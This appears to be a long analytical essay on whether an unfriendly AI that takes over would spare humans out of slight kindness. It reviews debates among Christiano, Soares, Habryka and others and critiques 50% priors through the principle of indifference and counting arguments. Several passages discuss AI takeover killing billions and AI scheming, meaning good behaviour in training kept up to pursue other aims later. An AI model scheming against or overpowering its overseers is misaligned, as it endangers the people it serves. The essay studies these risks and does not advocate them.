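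Christiano asked Soares to imagine the roles reversed. Humans are about to reach a weaker species that can communicate clearly and whose preferences are about as coherent as ours, and they have no reason to kill it. Before they arrive, one member of the species argues that humans gain nothing from murder and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, so perhaps they will let the species carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is certain that humans will have strong opinions about how its society should look and will transform it into something about as bad as death. Christiano thought the case for the narrow target looked much weaker from this side, where we are the powerful party and can ask ourselves what we would do.

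Kindness is a larger target if the helper listens to objections. A helper that stops when a creature struggles can start with a poor idea of what the creature wants and make many mistakes without doing lasting harm, while one that acts once and never checks the result has to be right from the start. For example, someone who offers food to an unfamiliar animal doesn't need to understand its digestion if she takes the food away when it backs off.

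Soares answered that the creatures might not object. He pictured beings without very consistent preferences, who approve of each change and end up in a state they would have rejected at the outset. Nobody checks the result against what they would originally have wanted, because no step looks harmful. The same could happen to a person who accepts a series of small improvements to her mind, each of which makes the next seem attractive.

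Christiano replied that he was asking only whether an attempt to help would end in something that the helped creatures consider as bad as death, not claiming that a kind agent would extrapolate anyone's volition correctly. This standard is much easier to meet, because creatures that can talk will object early and in large numbers to being killed, but may never notice that someone is leading them astray. Another participant thought that almost any way of judging human wishes would pick up the wish not to die, or at least not to die out. He pointed out that people often go to great lengths to protect an endangered species while doing very little for what its individual members want. This is somewhat reassuring, but protecting humanity as a species could mean keeping only a few hundred people alive in a breeding programme.

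A contributor to the 2024 discussion of the exchange argued that humans learned to stop when others object largely from people who had suffered from bad care and could do something about it. Over many generations the recipients of care pushed back, and philosophers and scientists took note of their complaints. He thought that a medieval person with superhuman powers would probably make his loved ones miserable because he would lack what later generations had learned. This learning depended on the recipients' power to insist, so he thought an AI that never faced such pressure would care about humans more in the way that humans care about animals or foreign cultures.

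This is awkward for Christiano because he defines kindness as concern for those who have no power to insist on it. Still, the lesson seems to carry over to some extent. A dog cannot punish its owner, but if it yelps while its owner is trying to help it, most owners stop. People mostly do terrible things to animals when they want something else, such as meat, and are not trying to help. The human record therefore gives more support to Christiano's claim about how helpers behave than to the broader hope that the weak will do well among the strong.

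By the end of the exchange, Soares had changed his view a little. He wrote that preferences about existing agents might be a common result when a mind's drives develop haphazardly. He thought this plausibly gave at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it prefers. He also mentioned that such an AI might confine humanity and then wreck it by giving people power before wisdom. He did not know what he would eventually conclude.

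The concession involves only a small probability, but it changes the subject of the dispute, because an AI that warps people still gives them weight, though in a way they would not have chosen. Another participant thought that humans whom an AI had optimised along some odd dimension would probably still be people in the ways he cared about. Soares's later public statements do not dwell on such possibilities. In the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky still expected a rush to build superintelligence to slaughter countless people alive today and ruin the future that many technology enthusiasts hope for.

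### Whether kindness survives long reflection

Habryka granted that an AI of roughly human ability might share our idea of kindness, though he considered this unlikely overall. Even if it did, he expected the AI to stop sharing that idea as it became far more powerful and revised its picture of the world.

Habryka compared concern for existing weak agents to caring about having a single continuous stream of consciousness. The idea of a single stream seems clear enough to people now, but someone who could copy herself and edit her memories would have to decide what she had really cared about, and different people might decide differently. He thought that concern for existing weak agents depends on several ideas that could break down in the same way, including "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences". He supposed that it might break down in thousands or even millions of ways, and he would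 not be surprised to disagree with other humans about the result.

An AI might be kind to an idealised version of humans. In an example Habryka called very speculative, an AI that had learned from internet text might have as its ideal human a mind that was much better at producing such text. He expected that few such ideals would count as human by his own standards, so an AI could still be kind to what it called humans after all actual humans had died.

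Christiano took Habryka to be describing something close to utilitarianism, in which existing creatures get no more consideration than those that could be created in their place. Habryka rejected this description. He said that someone from an earlier age might be shocked that people in the future would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people came to think that the idea of a god did not refer to anything real, and what they had cared about turned into something else. They do not feel that they abandoned these beings for the sake of efficiency. Habryka expected that future humans might see our concern for many other kinds of being in much the same way.

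The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that this seemed to imply that humans, after enough thought, would choose human extinction and use the resources for something else, which he considered implausible. He could imagine switching off copies of himself to free up resources, but partly because he already accepts that his wiser self may make that choice. He did not expect to kill people who wanted to go on living, and he thought most humans or aliens would also preserve existing beings who objected to being destroyed. He added that many would make trades or binding commitments before reflecting, even if this was unwise, so their current preferences could affect what happens long after they would otherwise have changed their minds.

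(Greenblatt's later view, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that large fractions of people would die if misaligned AIs took over but that literal human extinction seems unlikely. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.)

Habryka answered that Greenblatt was relying on the ordinary notion of a preference, one of the ideas Habryka expected to break down. This is hard to argue with, but if we cannot say what anyone will want after reflection because all the words will have changed their meaning, we also cannot say that they will want something fatal to us. Habryka gets from uncertainty to pessimism by assuming that most of the endpoints would be bad for existing humans. Like Soares's assumption about the ways to care, this is a claim about a fraction that nobody has measured.

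Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, argued that agents would protect their kindness from reflection. They would not go through with self-improvement if the result would horrify them. An AI with anything close to kindness would therefore try to steer its own development towards a recognisably kind result. Ngo saw no good argument for being very confident that AIs would have no kindness at all when they begin to improve themselves.

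Habryka replied that an agent's reflection would horrify him, but not the agent, because he does not share its starting assumptions. He gave the example of people who have reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and pain matter. They endorse that reasoning, but he finds it deeply horrifying.

Ngo's argument works well against changes that an agent can foresee and dislikes. It is weaker against a long series of changes that the agent approves of one at a time. Soares raised the same difficulty about creatures receiving help, but here the powerful agent drifts instead. Another participant suggested that drift might be less dangerous than Habryka supposed, because a nice person doesn't try to be as nice as possible and so doesn't seek out strange situations where the idea of niceness gives its most extreme result. If kindness usually works this way, the agent may never apply the concept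 far outside ordinary situations.

Habryka's objection applies equally to humans. If he is right about reflection, humanity might turn out unkind too, and we should be less confident that humans are an example of lasting kindness. If Greenblatt is right about humans, anyone who expects other minds to lose their kindness has to explain why we would keep ours.

### Leaving the weak alone

Most of these difficulties arise because the powerful agent is trying to do something for the weak. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the exchange, proposed starting with strict non-intervention. The powerful agent would treat the weak beings and their surroundings as a closed system, set aside some resources for it, and let it run indefinitely. He offered this as a rough first approximation to kindness. A better account would specify which outside influences a given kind of being could encounter without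 being corrupted.

Nesov thought it was a mistake to describe kindness in terms of preferences. An agent that thinks about satisfying preferences looks for ways to intervene and for value it has not yet captured, while one that thinks about boundaries tries to offer acceptable options without manipulating anyone. Under the boundaries approach, the baby grows up because nobody stops it, and the fish never learn the meaning of friendship. Another participant similarly said that if he were worried that giving aliens power or wisdom would ruin their lives, he would not give them any.

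In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a similar attitude and traced it to the liberal tradition in politics. "Clippy" is a nickname for the AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks niceness includes giving direct weight to what others want. He thinks it also includes respect for boundaries, which lets people with different values live peacefully side by side.

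Carlsmith asked readers to imagine a group of law-abiding, cooperative humans whose main wish is to make paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens, and the rich ones own warehouses. Their neighbours may think this a sad waste of money, but a liberal would leave them alone. Carlsmith contrasted this with "meddling preferences", which are preferences about what others do in a space that is properly theirs. An agent that wants the whole universe to be as good as possible has meddling preferences about all of it, however fine its idea of goodness. He therefore thinks that someone with enough power who acted on utilitarianism would also get rid of existing people and use their atoms for something happier.

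Non-interference is plausibly a large target. The idea is simple to state, and it does not require the powerful agent to understand what the weak agents want. Other species would probably also have reason to ask about it. If most species or their AIs end up with some trace of it, Soares's long list of ways to care would matter less.

But an agent that leaves others alone must decide what belongs to them. The sea-dwellers' AI might never touch their ocean and still take all the sunlight that falls on it, if it does not think of sunlight as theirs. They would freeze even though the AI never crossed the boundary it had in mind. Carlsmith admitted that an ethics of boundaries has to deal with many hard cases of this kind, such as when something becomes someone's property and whether wild animals have rights to their territory. Human boundaries also have exceptions, such as the rule that parents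 may not torture their children even though they may otherwise run their own households.

Some of these details could vary widely without endangering us. An AI could draw the boundary at the edge of the atmosphere or beyond the Moon with little effect on our survival, provided it let sunlight through. But a boundary around each person's skin would kill everyone. So non-interference has a simple core, though someone still has to get a few details right.

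Leaving others alone also has risks, because a closed system is exposed to its own mistakes. Nesov observed that the danger from AI is an example, since it did not come to us from outside. If a powerful AI left humans entirely alone, they might build another AI that killed them or threatened the first AI's power. A comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion. But guarding people means watching them and sometimes stopping them, so the AI would no longer be leaving them alone.

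Carlsmith wanted to describe what human niceness consists of and how humans should treat beings with other values. He did not claim that many agents would converge on this ethics, or think its structure was especially natural. He also reported Yudkowsky's explanation of why a nice person trapped in an alien civilisation would not slaughter all the aliens to escape. Yudkowsky called this niceness "something very contingent and specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures". Mentioning evolved creatures leaves open the possibility that other evolved species would share it, even if AI would not.

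### Traces of cruelty

Christiano also argued that human preferences are a mixture of many drives, which vary within and between people. The more separate drives a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one is kind, and one may be enough if we are asking only for a trillionth.

If a mind has 1,000 independent drives of equal weight, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a survivable form of kindness, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is kind. With 5,000 drives, the chance is over 99%. In both cases, a single kind drive would have far more than a millionth of the total weight. So even if kindness is a small target, a mind with thousands of such drives would probably have at least one that hits it. The calculation fails if the drives are closely related, because if one isn't kind, the others probably won't be either.

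Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory and AI, pointed out that the same reasoning applies to worse preferences. If a trillionth of an AI's preferences could be concern for weak agents, another trillionth could be some other vaguely human preference, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies or the exercise of arbitrary power. He thought he might, from a purely selfish point of view, prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on the sum of its desires, though he added that he was very confused about how to think about such things.

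In the model with 1,000 drives, suppose that each is as likely to be cruel as it is to be kind. The probability of at least one kind drive is still 63%, but the probability of having a kind drive and no cruel one is only 23%. With 5,000 drives, the probability of kindness without cruelty falls below 1%. A mind with enough variety to make a trace of kindness nearly certain is therefore nearly certain to have a trace of cruelty too. How such a mind would act is still unclear, since its cruelty might have different targets from its kindness or much less weight. But anyone who argues that variety alone makes kindness likely has to explain why cruelty would not come with it.

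Christiano, who had set spite aside, agreed that an AI might well care about humans in a way that conflicts with what they want. But he thought the pressures that produce spite are far weaker in AI training than they were in human evolution, because he could not see what an AI would gain from spite during training. Dai suggested that an AI might become spiteful by competing with other AIs, or because a developer tried to give it a sense of justice.

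If Christiano is right about the difference between evolution and training, Dai's worry is more serious for the species question than for the machine question. The sea-dwellers' ancestors competed with each other for millions of years, and some of them may have done well by being vindictive. Humans went through something similar, and some of us are cruel. An agent can also pass Christiano's threshold and still do the weak more harm than good. One contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* objected that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but much more on producing meat, cheese and eggs, against the animals' wishes.

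Dai also worried that the long discussion of kindness accompanying Christiano's 50% estimate would mislead readers. They might picture a small utopia in the half of cases where a takeover did not kill billions, with everyone living a long and happy life on a trillionth of the universe. Another participant guessed that a little kindness in an AI does not reliably predict whether most humans survive, because other preferences could outweigh it and an AI might spare people as part of a bargain. Christiano agreed and said that his 50% already included other causes of mass death, such as spite or fighting during the takeover.

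The common-question reply does not favour kindness over cruelty. Every species that builds AI has reason to ask whether its AI will torment it, and humans did not choose that question to suit themselves either. If asking a common question were enough to give kindness a substantial starting probability, it would be enough to give cruelty one too.

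## Assigning even odds to a yes-or-no question

After arguing that the objection to ice cream doesn't apply to kindness, Zhang reasoned that whether an AI will be kind is a yes-or-no question, and we don't know the answer. A uniform prior, which gives every option on a list the same starting probability, therefore puts the chance at 50%. He offered this as his reading of Christiano's argument.

Christiano argued differently in his own comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He wrote that he had no idea under what conditions evolved life would be kind, and he relied on the one intelligent species that anyone has observed. He thought this single observation counted for more than guesses about how common kindness is among possible minds, because those guesses were so poorly grounded. A starting figure of 50% is another such guess, so his objection applies to it as well as to a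 figure near zero.

The even-odds step is Zhang's, though it is easy to credit it to Christiano because 50% comes up elsewhere in the exchange. Soares asked Christiano whether he was arguing that, since humans are the only minds we have seen and they ended up caring a little about what other creatures want, perhaps we start with a 50% chance or so that this will happen again. In the same paraphrase, arguments about the accidents of human history might lower the figure to 10%, but not to 0.1%. This 50% is an estimate for someone who has already seen one kind species, whereas Zhang's needs no examples. Christiano's own 50% was the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions.

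So the argument from ignorance is Zhang's, and he gave it in half a sentence.

### The principle of indifference

Zhang was using what the economist Keynes, who criticised it, called the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). It holds that if we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives over the others, they are all equally probable relative to what we know. The same rule underlies Laplace's 1814 definition of an event's probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases, provided that we are equally undecided about each case.

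The rule works well in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a prize behind one of three doors. Someone with no information about where the prize is has a one-in-three chance of picking the right door, and it is hard to describe the doors in a way that gives a different answer.

The same entry gives a harder case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which belongs to a family of paradoxes that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. How likely is it that the next cube will have a side of six inches or less? If we treat every length as equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with six-inch sides has faces of a quarter of a square foot, so if we treat every face area as equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If we treat every volume as equally likely, it is 1/8. The answers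 differ even though we know the same things about the factory in each case.

This problem also affects Zhang's question, even though it has only two possible answers. Terrence Fine pointed out in 1973 that someone who is ignorant about a list of alternatives is also ignorant about the smaller alternatives into which they divide. Suppose the sea-dwellers give "kind" and "not kind" a probability of 1/2 each. One of them then objects that an unkind AI might kill them, reshape them into something it likes better, or ignore them while it takes whatever it needs. Together with "kind", that makes four alternatives, and if they are all given equal probability, the probability of kindness falls to 1/4.

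Another sea-dweller prefers to divide the good outcomes. A kind AI might leave them alone, grant their wishes, or help them grow wiser. Without learning anything about the AI, they can get a 3/4 probability of kindness by keeping "not kind" whole, or return to 1/2 by dividing both sides equally.

### Questions with only two answers

A question's yes-or-no form isn't enough to give "yes" a 50% chance. If it were, ice cream would have a 50% chance of being the sea-dwellers' favourite food, and so would frozen yogurt and gelato. Those probabilities add up to 150%, but only one food can be the favourite, so the total can't be more than 100%.

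Zhang would give even odds only to a question that humans have not singled out because of their own history. This test excludes ice cream, but it allows many questions that can't all be answered yes. A species has as much reason to ask whether its AI will be mostly cruel, or mostly indifferent, as whether it will be mostly kind. At most one of the three can be true, so they can't all start at 50%.

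Nobody who understands the question is completely ignorant about it. This would be a problem for a defender of even odds who said that the 50% is meant for someone who knows nothing at all, and that anyone who can list three kinds of unkindness already knows something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is doubtful that complete ignorance ever occurs outside artificial examples. Even with a coin, we have seen many tosses and know some of the physics.

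That leaves cases where we have evidence and it is evenly balanced, and here the principle may be circular. To say that the evidence supports kindness and unkindness equally, we have to weigh it, and the most obvious way is to ask how probable it makes each of them. If we could do that, we would not need the principle. Someone who says "I have no more reason to say yes than no" has already judged that the two sides balance, even if they sound as though they are only admitting ignorance.

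### What could favour one list over another

The reason for treating a die's six faces alike is physical. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously so that each face has the same chance. Turning the die over before the roll would give nobody a reason to change a bet. Because the faces are interchangeable, it makes sense to list six outcomes instead of two, such as "six" and "not six".

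"Kind" and "not kind" are not interchangeable in this way. An AI is kind only if it meets a certain condition, while "not kind" covers every AI that fails to meet it, whatever its other goals are. Rolling a six and not rolling a six differ in the same respect, and nobody gives them even odds. The comparison shows that we can't get the odds by counting labels. It doesn't show that kindness is as unlikely as rolling a six, and kindness could be more likely than not, as rolling five or lower is.

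The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to generalize the appeal to symmetry. He proposed that if we have the same knowledge in two problems, we should assign the same probabilities in both. We should therefore find every way of restating a problem that leaves our knowledge unchanged, and choose probabilities that stay the same under all of them. When only one assignment has this property, it no longer matters how we list the possibilities.

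With the cubes, for example, we could spread our probability evenly over the logarithm of the side, so that each halving of the size is as likely as the next. Squaring or cubing a length only doubles or triples its logarithm, so sides, faces and volumes would then give the same answer. But this requires a smallest possible cube. Without one, there are infinitely many halvings, and we cannot give each the same positive probability without the total exceeding 100%.

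Philosophers still disagree about how widely Jaynes's method applies. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel concluded that neither Jaynes's solution nor a rival one succeeds, and that the paradox still refutes the principle as a general rule. "We can't get numerical probabilities out of nothing," he wrote. The encyclopedia entry is milder, suggesting that the principle is acceptable in simple cases like the three doors, as long as nobody overstates its scope. That view doesn't help Zhang much, because the question about kindness has too little in common with the three doors.

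If simplicity is to help set the odds, it has to be the simplicity of the answers on the list rather than the shortness of the list. Every question, including the one about ice cream, has a list of just two rival answers, which is the shortest possible.

The best reason to prefer one list of alternatives over another is knowledge of the process that produces the outcomes. If the sea-dwellers knew that a single early step in training determines whether an AI is kind, and that this step goes either way about equally often, they would be right to use two alternatives and even odds. If they knew that training first determines which of four equally common types an AI will be, and that only one type is kind, they would be right to say 1/4. But neither they nor we know either of these things.

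### How the odds change with the threshold

Kindness comes in degrees, which makes the problem more like the cubes. Christiano set his thresholds at one millionth and one trillionth of an agent's resources.

Each threshold gives a separate yes-or-no question. "Is the AI's degree of kindness above one trillionth?" gets 50%, and so do "Is it above one millionth?" and "Is it above one half?" If the degree were between a trillionth and a millionth, the answer to the first question would be yes and the answer to the second would be no. Giving both questions the same probability therefore leaves no chance that the degree is in that range. Someone who applied the rule to every threshold would have to believe that the AI spends either nothing on the weak or everything it has.

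We could instead choose one distribution for the degree and calculate the chance that it exceeds each threshold. The natural first choice is to treat every share between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that the degree exceeds one trillionth is then 1 minus one trillionth, or near certainty. But this distribution also, oddly, gives even odds that the AI would devote more than half of everything it has to the weak, and a 90% chance that it would devote more than a tenth.

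People who think about such tiny shares usually compare them by powers of ten, so they find it more natural to say that the degree is as likely to lie between a billionth and a hundred-millionth as between a tenth and 1. This is a uniform prior over the logarithm of the degree. If the smallest degree allowed is 10⁻ᵐ, the range covers *m* powers of ten, and the chance of exceeding 10⁻ᵏ is *k*/*m*. The chance of exceeding one trillionth (10⁻¹²) is therefore 12/24, or 50%, if the smallest degree is 10⁻²⁴, and 12% if it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

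Neither of these distributions gives any probability to a degree of exactly zero, although many people think zero is the most likely value. An AI might not care at all what happens to the weak, just as most people don't care how many pebbles are on a particular beach. To include this possibility, we can put a lump of probability *z* on zero and spread the remainder as before, which multiplies every other probability by 1 − *z*.

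| Starting assumption about the degree of kindness | Chance it exceeds one trillionth | Chance it exceeds one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| Every share from 0 to 1 equally likely | nearly 100% | 99.9999% |
| Every power of ten down to 10⁻²⁴ equally likely | 50% | 25% |
| Every power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ equally likely | 12% | 6% |
| Half on exactly zero, the rest over powers of ten down to 10⁻²⁴ | 25% | 12.5% |
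| Half on exactly zero, the rest over powers of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 6% | 3% |

All five rows are attempts to express ignorance. The second reproduces Zhang's figure for a trillionth only because its floor, 10⁻²⁴, is twice as many powers of ten below 1 as the threshold, and nothing about kindness is a reason to choose that floor.

We could use physics to set a floor on the degree of kindness. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so an agent that owned all of it and had a degree of kindness below 10⁻⁸⁰ would give away less than one atom. With that floor, the chance of a degree of kindness of at least a trillionth is 15%. But an AI that controlled only our solar system would have about 10⁵⁷ atoms, and the same reasoning would give 21%. It is hard to believe that the chance of kindness depends on how many atoms the AI controls.

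The table also helps to interpret the 90% confidence in a degree below one trillionth that Christiano attributed to Soares and Yudkowsky. Someone could reach that number with no lump at zero and a floor of 10⁻¹²⁰, or with a lump of 80% at zero and a floor of 10⁻²⁴. In the first case they would think nearly every AI cares about people to some absurdly small degree, and in the second that most AIs don't care at all. These are different beliefs about how minds get their motives, and evidence against one might not count against the other.

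The degree needed for survival depends on how much the AI owns. An AI that has only the Sun would have to spare about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its output for Earth, and the second row of the table gives a 39% chance of a high enough degree. If the AI has a hundred billion such stars, the share it needs to spare is a hundred billion times smaller, and the chance rises to 85%. This increase holds only if the AI gives away a fixed share however rich it becomes, which some participants doubted.

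### One species or many

Even odds for one species still leave us to decide what to believe about two. If each has a 50% chance of being kind and the two are independent, like separate coin tosses, there is a 1/4 chance that both are kind.

Alternatively, we could be unsure how common kindness is. Let *p* be the fraction of builder species that are kind, and treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Any one species still has a 50% chance of being kind, because the average value of *p* is 1/2. But the chance that two species are both kind is the average of *p*², which is 1/3. The chance that exactly one is kind is also 1/3, and so is the chance that neither is.

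The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out the difference in general terms. For three individuals and one property, there are eight complete descriptions of which individuals have it. If all eight are equally likely, the probability that all three have it is 1/8. Carnap preferred to give each possible total (three, two, one or none) a probability of 1/4 and divide it equally among the descriptions with that total. His method gives uniform worlds more weight, so the probability that all three have the property is 1/4. For any number of individuals, it gives the same results as treating every value of *p* as equally likely.

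With a hundred builder species, the two methods give very different probabilities. If each species' kindness is decided by an independent fair coin toss, there is a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 of them are kind, and the chance that none is kind is less than one in 10³⁰. If every value of *p* is equally likely, there is a 21% chance that between 40 and 60 are kind, and about a 1% chance that none is.

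The coin-toss version therefore amounts to a very confident claim that roughly half of all builder species are kind, which nobody could know from ignorance. A person who says 50% because they have no idea how kindness arises should usually think species are likely to turn out alike, since whatever they don't know about evolution or learning probably affects many species at once. In the extreme case, either all builder species are kind or none are, so the probability that two are both kind is 1/2. In general, if each species has even odds, that probability is 1/4 plus the variance of *p*, where the variance can be anything from 0 to 1/4.

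If species are independent, the human example would also be useless as evidence about aliens, because finding that one species is kind wouldn't change the odds that another is.

Physicists have faced the same choice of how to count. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states, left or right. If we count the particles separately, there are four equally likely arrangements, and the probability that both are on the left is 1/4. If we count only how many are on each side, there are three, and the probability is 1/3. Photons follow the second rule. Electrons follow neither, because two of them can never share a state. The first rule, which may look the most natural, doesn't apply exactly to any known particle. Physicists had to learn this by looking at how particles behave, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody could have worked it out in advance by thinking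 about ignorance.

### Counting arguments about the goals of AI

There is a similar dispute about counting arguments, which start from the claim that one kind of outcome can happen in many more ways than another. The argument about AI is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so an AI will probably end up with a goal that isn't, unless there is a strong reason to expect otherwise.

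Some writers have used this reasoning to predict scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it plans to pursue other aims later. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger illustrated it with three kinds of obedient believer. Christ wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to follow the Bible, so he has to find out what it says. Blaise Pascal, who is like a scheming AI, obeys because he fears punishment, and he could want anything else at all. Hubinger argued that there is essentially one Christ, several possible Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, so it takes less information to pick out a Pascal.

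Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. There are many more ways for a neural network to memorise its training examples and get everything else wrong than there are for it to get everything else right. By the same reasoning, networks should fail on new examples. They often do well on them, so Belrose and Pope concluded that such arguments are unsound in this area. They blamed the principle of indifference, which they consider invalid in general, and estimated the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

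One critic of Belrose and Pope agreed that a uniform prior over goals makes no sense, but doubted that any serious writer had relied on one, since the older arguments usually mention complexity and bits of information. Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope were criticising, had warned that indifference was not enough without some account of which networks training favours. Another critic thought counting arguments were some evidence for scheming, but weak, and that putting the chance of scheming at 0.1% was far too confident. He thought the possibility that developers might reward scheming by accident was a better argument for expecting it.

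The most instructive reply was that the parody relies on counting the wrong things. Suppose a network has to draw a curve through some points whose true pattern is a straight line. Only one straight line passes through those points, but an enormous number of wiggly curves do too. A network is more like a computer program than a curve, though, and many programs can draw the same curve. If 20 bits of a 1,000-bit program are enough to specify the line and the other 980 can be anything, about one in a million programs of that length draws the line. If a particular wiggly curve takes 100 bits to specify, only one program in 2¹⁰⁰ draws it. Counting programs therefore gives the line 2⁸⁰ times as much weight as that wiggly curve, whereas counting curves would weight them equally.

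On this reply, we can still argue by counting, but the result depends on what we count, and we need to know something about neural networks to choose well. Belrose and Pope could say much the same about scheming.

A later forum post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, returned to Bertrand. Suppose we inscribe an equilateral triangle in a circle and pick a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we pick it. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The post concluded that "random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the choice is made. It compared counting an AI's goals to judging the sizes of countries on a Mercator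 map, where Greenland looks almost as large as Africa.

One commenter accepted that no single way of listing goals is correct, but objected that almost every way gives friendly goals a very small share unless someone builds friendliness in. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, because a claim about almost every way of listing goals depends on how we count those ways.

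The author also gave an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would presumably produce blobs of brain, and hardly any would produce creatures with legs. Yet legs are common among the known animals that are this intelligent, all of which descend from creatures that had to move around and find food. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, made a related comparison with creationists, who count the possible arrangements of a protein, find that very few work, and conclude that evolution could not have found one, even though evolution doesn't pick proteins at random from all the possibilities.

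These examples show that a process can make a rare thing common, but not that any process makes kindness common. The post's author did not claim to know how hard it would be to create one that does.

Soares also relies on counting when he claims that most ways of caring about weak agents would not preserve humanity. If each way is equally probable, a survivable kind of care looks improbable, but if "survivable" and "not survivable" are equally probable, it has even odds. Anyone who rejects Zhang's 50% because it depends on how the possibilities are listed should not accept a figure near zero just because a list of bad outcomes is long.

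### Working without a single starting number

One alternative is to weight each possibility by its simplicity. The usual method is to write each possible goal as a string of bits and halve its weight for each extra bit. If kindness takes ten more bits to describe than indifference, it starts out 1,024 times less likely. The count of programs above gives a similar result, because when a program uses few of its bits, the others can be set in many ways.

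Under such a prior, simplicity matters a lot, though Zhang said it was not the main point. Soares contrasted two kinds of care, granting the wishes of the weak and doing right by them, and these could have very different prior probabilities.

This method gives a sensible answer for ice cream. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* imagined giving an idealised agent a goal drawn at random, with shorter descriptions more likely. He would bet at 999,999 to 1 that the agent would not want to spend its time making anime cat-girls. The post's author broadly agreed but suspected that there is no single correct way of encoding goals. Kindness has a short description in a language with one symbol for "what another agent wants", but a very long one in a language that has only positions and speeds of particles. An AI that deals with people probably needs such a symbol to predict them. But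 a system can understand a value without sharing it, as a commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* pointed out.

Another option is to give a range instead of a single number. Critics of the principle of indifference often say that someone who is completely ignorant should use such a range, called an imprecise probability, perhaps all the way from 0 to 1. The post on counting arguments leans toward this view, saying that we should not assign 50% when we know so little about how an AI will get its goals.

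The commenter replied with a bet about some other world whose fate depends on its AI and can't affect you. You get a billion dollars if the AI spares everyone there and pay one cent if it doesn't. The commenter thought that it would be absurd to refuse, and that anyone who accepts must think the chance of survival is more than about one in a hundred billion. The author admitted that his bets would reveal some probabilities. He said he would be reluctant to bet near even odds and more willing the further the odds were from even.

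A range of probabilities can describe this behaviour. Suppose someone thinks the chance of kindness is between 10% and 60%, and she can trade a ticket that pays $1 if the AI turns out kind. She buys it for less than 10 cents, sells it for more than 60 cents, and does nothing at prices in between. The bet about the billion dollars is easy for her because it is a good deal at either end of the range.

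Ranges also change with evidence. If she learns something that is ten times as likely when an AI is kind as when it isn't, her range of 10% to 60% becomes about 53% to 94%. But if she had started with the whole range from 0 to 1, no amount of evidence would narrow it, because evidence can't shift a probability of exactly 0 or 1. So to learn anything, she has to start with a narrower range, and her ignorance gives her no basis for choosing its endpoints.

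It may be more useful to try several priors and see whether a conclusion holds under all of them. Suppose that the sea-dwellers would switch on their AI only if they were at least 99% sure that it would be kind, in the sense of having a degree above one trillionth. Under four of the five assumptions in the table, they would leave it off, and it makes no difference to them whether the correct figure is 6% or 50%. Christiano made a similar point about humans when he wrote, under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, that a 50% chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone is practically as alarming as a 95% chance. (Wei Dai found this very puzzling.)

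The exception is the assumption that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, under which they would switch the AI on at once. They could reasonably set that assumption aside, because it also implies a 90% chance that the AI would spend more than a tenth of its resources on them, and hardly anyone in the dispute expects that much generosity.

Ignorance is no better a reason to be nearly certain that an AI would have no kindness. If the sea-dwellers spread their probability evenly over powers of ten, they would need a floor of 10⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰ to bring the chance that their AI's degree of kindness exceeds one trillionth down to 0.1%. With a floor of 10⁻²⁴, they would need to put 99.8% on a degree of exactly zero, and they would have to know a good deal about how their AI acquires its motives to justify that.

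## What the single human example can show

Christiano based his argument on humans, the only technological species we know. We can compare his claim that humans would give weak agents much more than a millionth of their resources with what people spend. We can then ask how much kindness in humans should change our expectations about other species.

### How much humans give

World output is about $114 trillion a year, based on the United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026), which equates $571 billion with 0.5% of it. One millionth of world output is therefore about $114 million, or less than a cent and a half per person. The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, counted $174.3 billion of foreign aid from its main donors in 2025.

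| Use of money | Amount per year | Share of world output | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's threshold | $114 million | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Foreign aid (2025) | $174 billion | 0.15% | about 1,500 |
| Protecting and restoring nature (2023) | $220 billion | 0.19% | about 1,900 |
| Activities that harm nature (2023) | $7.3 trillion | 6.4% | about 64,000 |

On these figures, humans would pass the test even if only one dollar of aid in a thousand came from concern for the recipients.

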